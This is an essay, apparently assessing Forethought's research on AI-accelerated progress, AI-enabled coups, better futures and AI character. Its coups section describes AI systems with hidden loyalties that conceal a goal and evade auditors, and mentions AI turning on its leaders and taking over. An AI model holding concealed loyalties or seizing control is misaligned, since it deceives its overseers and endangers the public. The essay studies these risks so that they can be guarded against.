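A 26% share is far from the full automation in Eth and Davidson's model. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would speed up by only about a third. The actual effect may be larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is already close to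 the bottom of the range that Davidson and Houlden assumed for full automation.

Lifland and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project changed their forecasts sharply in response. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose, working alone, over the best human team without AI. Before this change, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

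Their earlier assessments are a reason for some caution. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that their forecasts had hardly changed. By November they thought the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. These are different measures, so the results can all be right, but the November change depends heavily on one estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

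Other forecasters reacted strongly to METR's estimate. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

The new evidence makes large-scale automation of AI research look much closer than it did in March 2025. It is weaker evidence about r, because a company can double its pace once without the pace continuing to rise. Davidson and Houlden also simulated a gradual build-up, in which AI helps more and more before it takes over the research completely. In that simulation, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%, but they think the increase came from more aggressive assumptions about r and the limits of software.

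## Research on AI-enabled coups and on governance after AGI

A rapid acceleration of AI progress would be politically dangerous even if every AI system did exactly what its owners wanted. Much of Forethought's other research is about who those owners would be and what people should settle before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

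### Why coups have needed people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that anyone seizing or holding a country, even a dictator, needs soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, and any of them might refuse. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In 1991, Soviet coup plotters ordered the Alpha Group special forces to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed.

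If AI systems replace soldiers, nobody will be left to refuse to take part in a coup unless designers build AI systems that refuse. Davidson and his co-authors consider AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. It would be better than top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and able to control robots. They expect the largest AI company to have enough chips by 2030 for about 10^23 operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17, so if AI used computation as efficiently as a brain does, that company could run between a million and ten billion copies.

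A plotter would not need to automate the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

### Loyalty and access

The simplest danger is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. Davidson and colleagues give several reasons why armed forces might accept such a system, even though they understand the importance of a sound chain of command. The head of state is often the formal commander, so a demand for obedience would look legitimate. It is hard to specify what an AI should do when authorities disagree about the law. And in a war, a badly checked system may seem less risky than losing.

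An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues consider executives at a leading AI company the most likely source, because those executives may come to control the AI that builds later AI. Researchers have already made small demonstration models that conceal a goal. In April 2025, giving a major product a hidden loyalty would have taken a lot of technical work, and coworkers would probably have noticed. Automation would remove many of those coworkers. Detection methods will improve, but outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or too little access to its training data.

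Exclusive access to the best AI would be dangerous even if no army used AI. Few organisations can afford to develop leading models, and they use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI progress accelerates, a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in ability. Access could also narrow inside a company, since researchers replaced by AI would no longer need the strongest models. A handful of people might then have superhuman help with political strategy, propaganda and hacking, and could hide how capable their AI was.

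These arguments mostly show what would become possible, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter added that a human coup attempt would make it much easier for AI to take over, since the plotter would have to trust AI systems with force and could not easily use people to control them. *AI-enabled coups* allows for a similar outcome, in which a coup succeeds until the AI systems turn on their leader.

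Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to put rules against helping with coups in their model specs (documents that describe how a model should behave) and their government contracts. They recommend that independent groups test whether models follow the rules, that auditors check models for hidden loyalties, and that security hold even against a company's senior executives. They also want companies to tell outsiders what their models can do and to give several independent institutions access to their strongest capabilities.

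Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments require all this by law or as a condition of purchase, and that legislatures have their own technical experts. They say armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, and that no one person should be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. They also advise against merging AI development into a single national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

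Davidson and colleagues accept that a leader planning a coup could try to remove these safeguards first. But they think some protections, such as oversight by a legislature, are hard for one person to remove, and that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. Their best argument is that nobody yet knows who would end up in control, so even very powerful people have a reason to support limits now.

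### Problems that cannot wait for better advisers

Many people who expect superintelligent AI think that only alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, needs work in advance. They reason that if alignment fails, AI will take over and nothing else will matter, and if it succeeds, AI can solve the remaining problems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. They see little point in people searching for new drugs themselves if AI will soon do it far better, and they would mostly leave nanotechnology until later too.

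Other problems will arise before AI is good enough to solve them. A group could use moderately advanced AI to take over a country, and any superintelligent adviser that came later would belong to that group. AI might also damage public reasoning before anyone can use it to work out how to prevent that.

Some opportunities will also close early. The last major international agreement on outer space has stood for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected new ones by about 2027. The Sun puts out roughly two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that industrialised space first could dominate the others without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest restrictions on claiming resources that would begin only when the space economy reached, say, 1% of the size of Earth's. They would also require broad international consent for missions beyond the solar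 system, which would leave time to consult better advisers before settlement began. Their urgency about a treaty comes mostly from private correspondence with senior international civil servants, so it is hard to check.

Digital minds, AI systems whose interests might matter morally, are a harder case. Nobody knows what would make an AI conscious. Companies have commercial reasons both to sell companions that act as if they have feelings and to train AI systems to deny that they have any interests. A later AI adviser's answers on this question might therefore be unreliable, because a company would already have shaped them.

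Giving digital minds legal rights could also go wrong. If each copy had a vote, whichever AI copied itself fastest would control elections. MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly call for more research, but they also suggest some minimum standards, such as letting a sentient AI refuse a task for good reasons.

The danger of waiting is clearest with values that become locked in. A regime's human supporters change their minds, grow old and die, but a government with an AI workforce could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal model and restore it at any time. A world government founded during the intelligence explosion might keep its original constitution for an extremely long time, because there would be no rival states to put pressure on it.

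MacAskill and Moorhouse think rivals could agree to share power while it is still uncertain who will win. The United States and China, for example, might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one had won, it would have no reason to make the deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises would be very hard to make credible. The argument also weakens if one side is already confident of winning.

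AI may not speed up some slow human institutions. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians serve fixed terms, so those in office when the acceleration starts may still be in office when it ends. AI researchers can influence their employers by threatening to leave, but only while their employers need them. Decision-makers may also fail to notice that an intelligence explosion has begun if each step looks modest. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggested agreeing in advance on what would mark the start, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026 is a different measure, but it suggests that such a point may be near.

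### How good a surviving future would be

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) asks what people should aim for beyond avoiding catastrophe. Altruists who focus on the long run have mostly tried to prevent extinction or a takeover by AI. MacAskill thinks improving the futures in which humanity survives is about as important, and may be more so.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives the model behind this view:

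expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S, for "Surviving", is the probability of getting through this century without anything that guarantees a nearly worthless future. F, for "Flourishing", is the average value of the future given survival in that sense, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. A future counts as nearly worthless if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

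Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* gives an example in which the chance of survival (S) is 80% and the expected value of the future if we survive (F) is 10% of the best possible. The future is then worth 8% of the best one in expectation. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival.

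The factor of 36 depends entirely on the inputs, and falls to 1.9 with S at 65% and F at 50%. Flourishing is the larger problem whenever S is higher than F. In the discussion of MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), one critic objected that nobody who had looked closely at AI alignment could put the chance of disaster below 10%. But the example already assumes a 20% chance, and raising it to 50% would still give a factor of 9.

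F is much more open to dispute. Forecasters produce estimates of extinction risk, but F depends on moral judgements about how much better the best world could be than a pleasant one. MacAskill points out that a medieval peasant might have taken today's rich countries for paradise, and that our own idea of utopia could fall as far short. Someone who thinks a free and prosperous world would have most of the value of the best one will reject the 10% figure, and therefore most of the argument.

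Forethought also argues that a world that needs saving from catastrophe is probably a bad one. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%, as before. But 95% of the catastrophe risk comes from the badly run world, so F averages only 1.9% in worlds saved from catastrophe. This makes preventing catastrophe about a fifth as valuable as it first appeared.

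A commenter replied that the correlation could be negative. The commenter argued that competition between companies and countries has driven much of human progress but also drives AI risk, so a single all-powerful government might make survival more likely and the future worse. MacAskill agreed, with caveats, that competition had driven progress in the past, but thought this history was an unclear guide to the future.

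MacAskill considers tractability the strongest objection to his view, because people may be unable to do much about F. A company can research alignment by itself, but space law and AI rights need governments to agree, and some will have selfish reasons not to. Early work may also be irrelevant by the time the problem arises.

He answers that AI safety looked just as hopeless a decade ago, until people worked on it. Forethought adds that most problems differ in tractability by no more than about a factor of 100. If work on Flourishing were ten times less tractable, the factor of 36 would fall to 3.6, which would still leave it ahead. If it were a hundred times less tractable, the factor would fall to 0.36, and the case for it would depend on Forethought's rough guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected.

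Lack of time may be a bigger obstacle, because new research fields take years to produce results. Forethought concedes that this work looks better if AGI is at least three years away. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which makes the objection considerably stronger than it was in August 2025.

### The work in 2026

Forethought has since moved towards choices that AI companies are making now. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) is about how obedient, honest or public-spirited AI systems should be. MacAskill and Davidson compare AI companies to an employer choosing the personality of the whole future workforce. In one scenario, a general tells a law-abiding AI to build a new regiment that is loyal only to him. The AI complies if it has no rule against creating other systems that break the law, while an AI with a different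 character would refuse and report him.

MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the objection that none of this will make much difference. Customers and governments may demand obedient AI, and a determined user can often get around a model's ethical constraints or retrain it. They reply that competition still leaves companies some freedom, especially over how their AI behaves in rare events. Constitutional crises are so uncommon that no company will lose many customers over its AI's behavior in one. Early choices may also shape what the public comes to expect.

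This seems right for ordinary users, but good character offers less protection against the person who worries Davidson most, an executive who can decide the AI's character. It would therefore have to come with the audits and security that Davidson and his co-authors recommended in 2025.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) applies the same thinking to AI advice. It is an exploratory note based on a couple of days' work, and its conclusions are very tentative.

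Forethought returned to coups in October and November 2026, when Stefan Torges wrote about single points of failure in military AI command and paths to extreme concentrations of power. Space has also become more prominent in Forethought's work. In a November podcast published in its *ForeWord* newsletter, former Forethought researcher Avi Parrack discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use that lead to keep rivals out of space.

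### Evidence of influence

Forethought reports in its fundraising material that 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's most pressing problems. Extreme power concentration is second on that list. Public evidence from 80,000 Hours itself is more limited. Its description of its podcast episode with Davidson confirms that it interviewed him about the coups report and released the episode on the day the report came out, which shows interest in the work but not that the work changed the ranking. 80,000 Hours is also not very independent of Forethought, because MacAskill cofounded both.

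Forethought gives two different accounts of its influence on the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, a venture capital firm founded by Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator. In one place it says that its research "led to the creation" of the fund, and in another that the research "helped to catalyze" it, which is a much weaker claim. Neither claim comes from Ralston.

Forethought also says its researchers contributed to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of advanced AI by more than 100 authors, but it does not say what they contributed.

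The claim to have influenced AI companies has better support, because some of their employees have given their own accounts. On Forethought's Manifund page, Ethan Perez writes that its work has been among the biggest influences on his safety research and led him to areas he had not considered or prioritised. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, says important people there and at Anthropic think highly of the group. He thinks this kind of research has a fantastic track record, but he is not confident it can still have a significant impact. Carlsmith, now at Anthropic, calls Forethought the best institution in the world for ambitious macrostrategy and singles out the coups report and *Better Futures*.

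Perez's comment is the most useful of the three because he describes a change in his own work. None of the commenters names a company policy that changed because of Forethought, although Forethought says its research has "fed into AI companies' plans".

A Manifund user called Serhat raised this problem in about October 2026. After reading several of Forethought's papers, he thought their conclusions were stronger than their evidence. Besides pointing to the wide estimates in the intelligence explosion research, he asked what evidence there was for how likely the different routes to a coup were, and how anyone could test whether the proposed safeguards would work. He did not accept citations, podcast views or influence among like-minded researchers as proof that any risk had fallen. He asked what independently verifiable outcome would show that the research was working, and what finding would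 persuade Forethought that a major part of its agenda was wrong. Forethought is not known to have replied.

Forethought lists ways it could fail, including choosing the wrong research questions, having good ideas that nobody acts on, and being too slow if AGI comes very soon. It doesn't say what would count as evidence that one of these had happened.

Parts of the research on coups can be tested, even though nobody can run an experiment on coups. Researchers could plant a harmless hidden loyalty in a model and see whether independent auditors find it. Anyone can check whether a company's published model spec requires its AI to refuse to help with a coup, and whether a government buys military AI from more than one supplier. Setting a target and a date for each would answer much of Serhat's first question, though it would be hard to show that Forethought had caused any of these outcomes.
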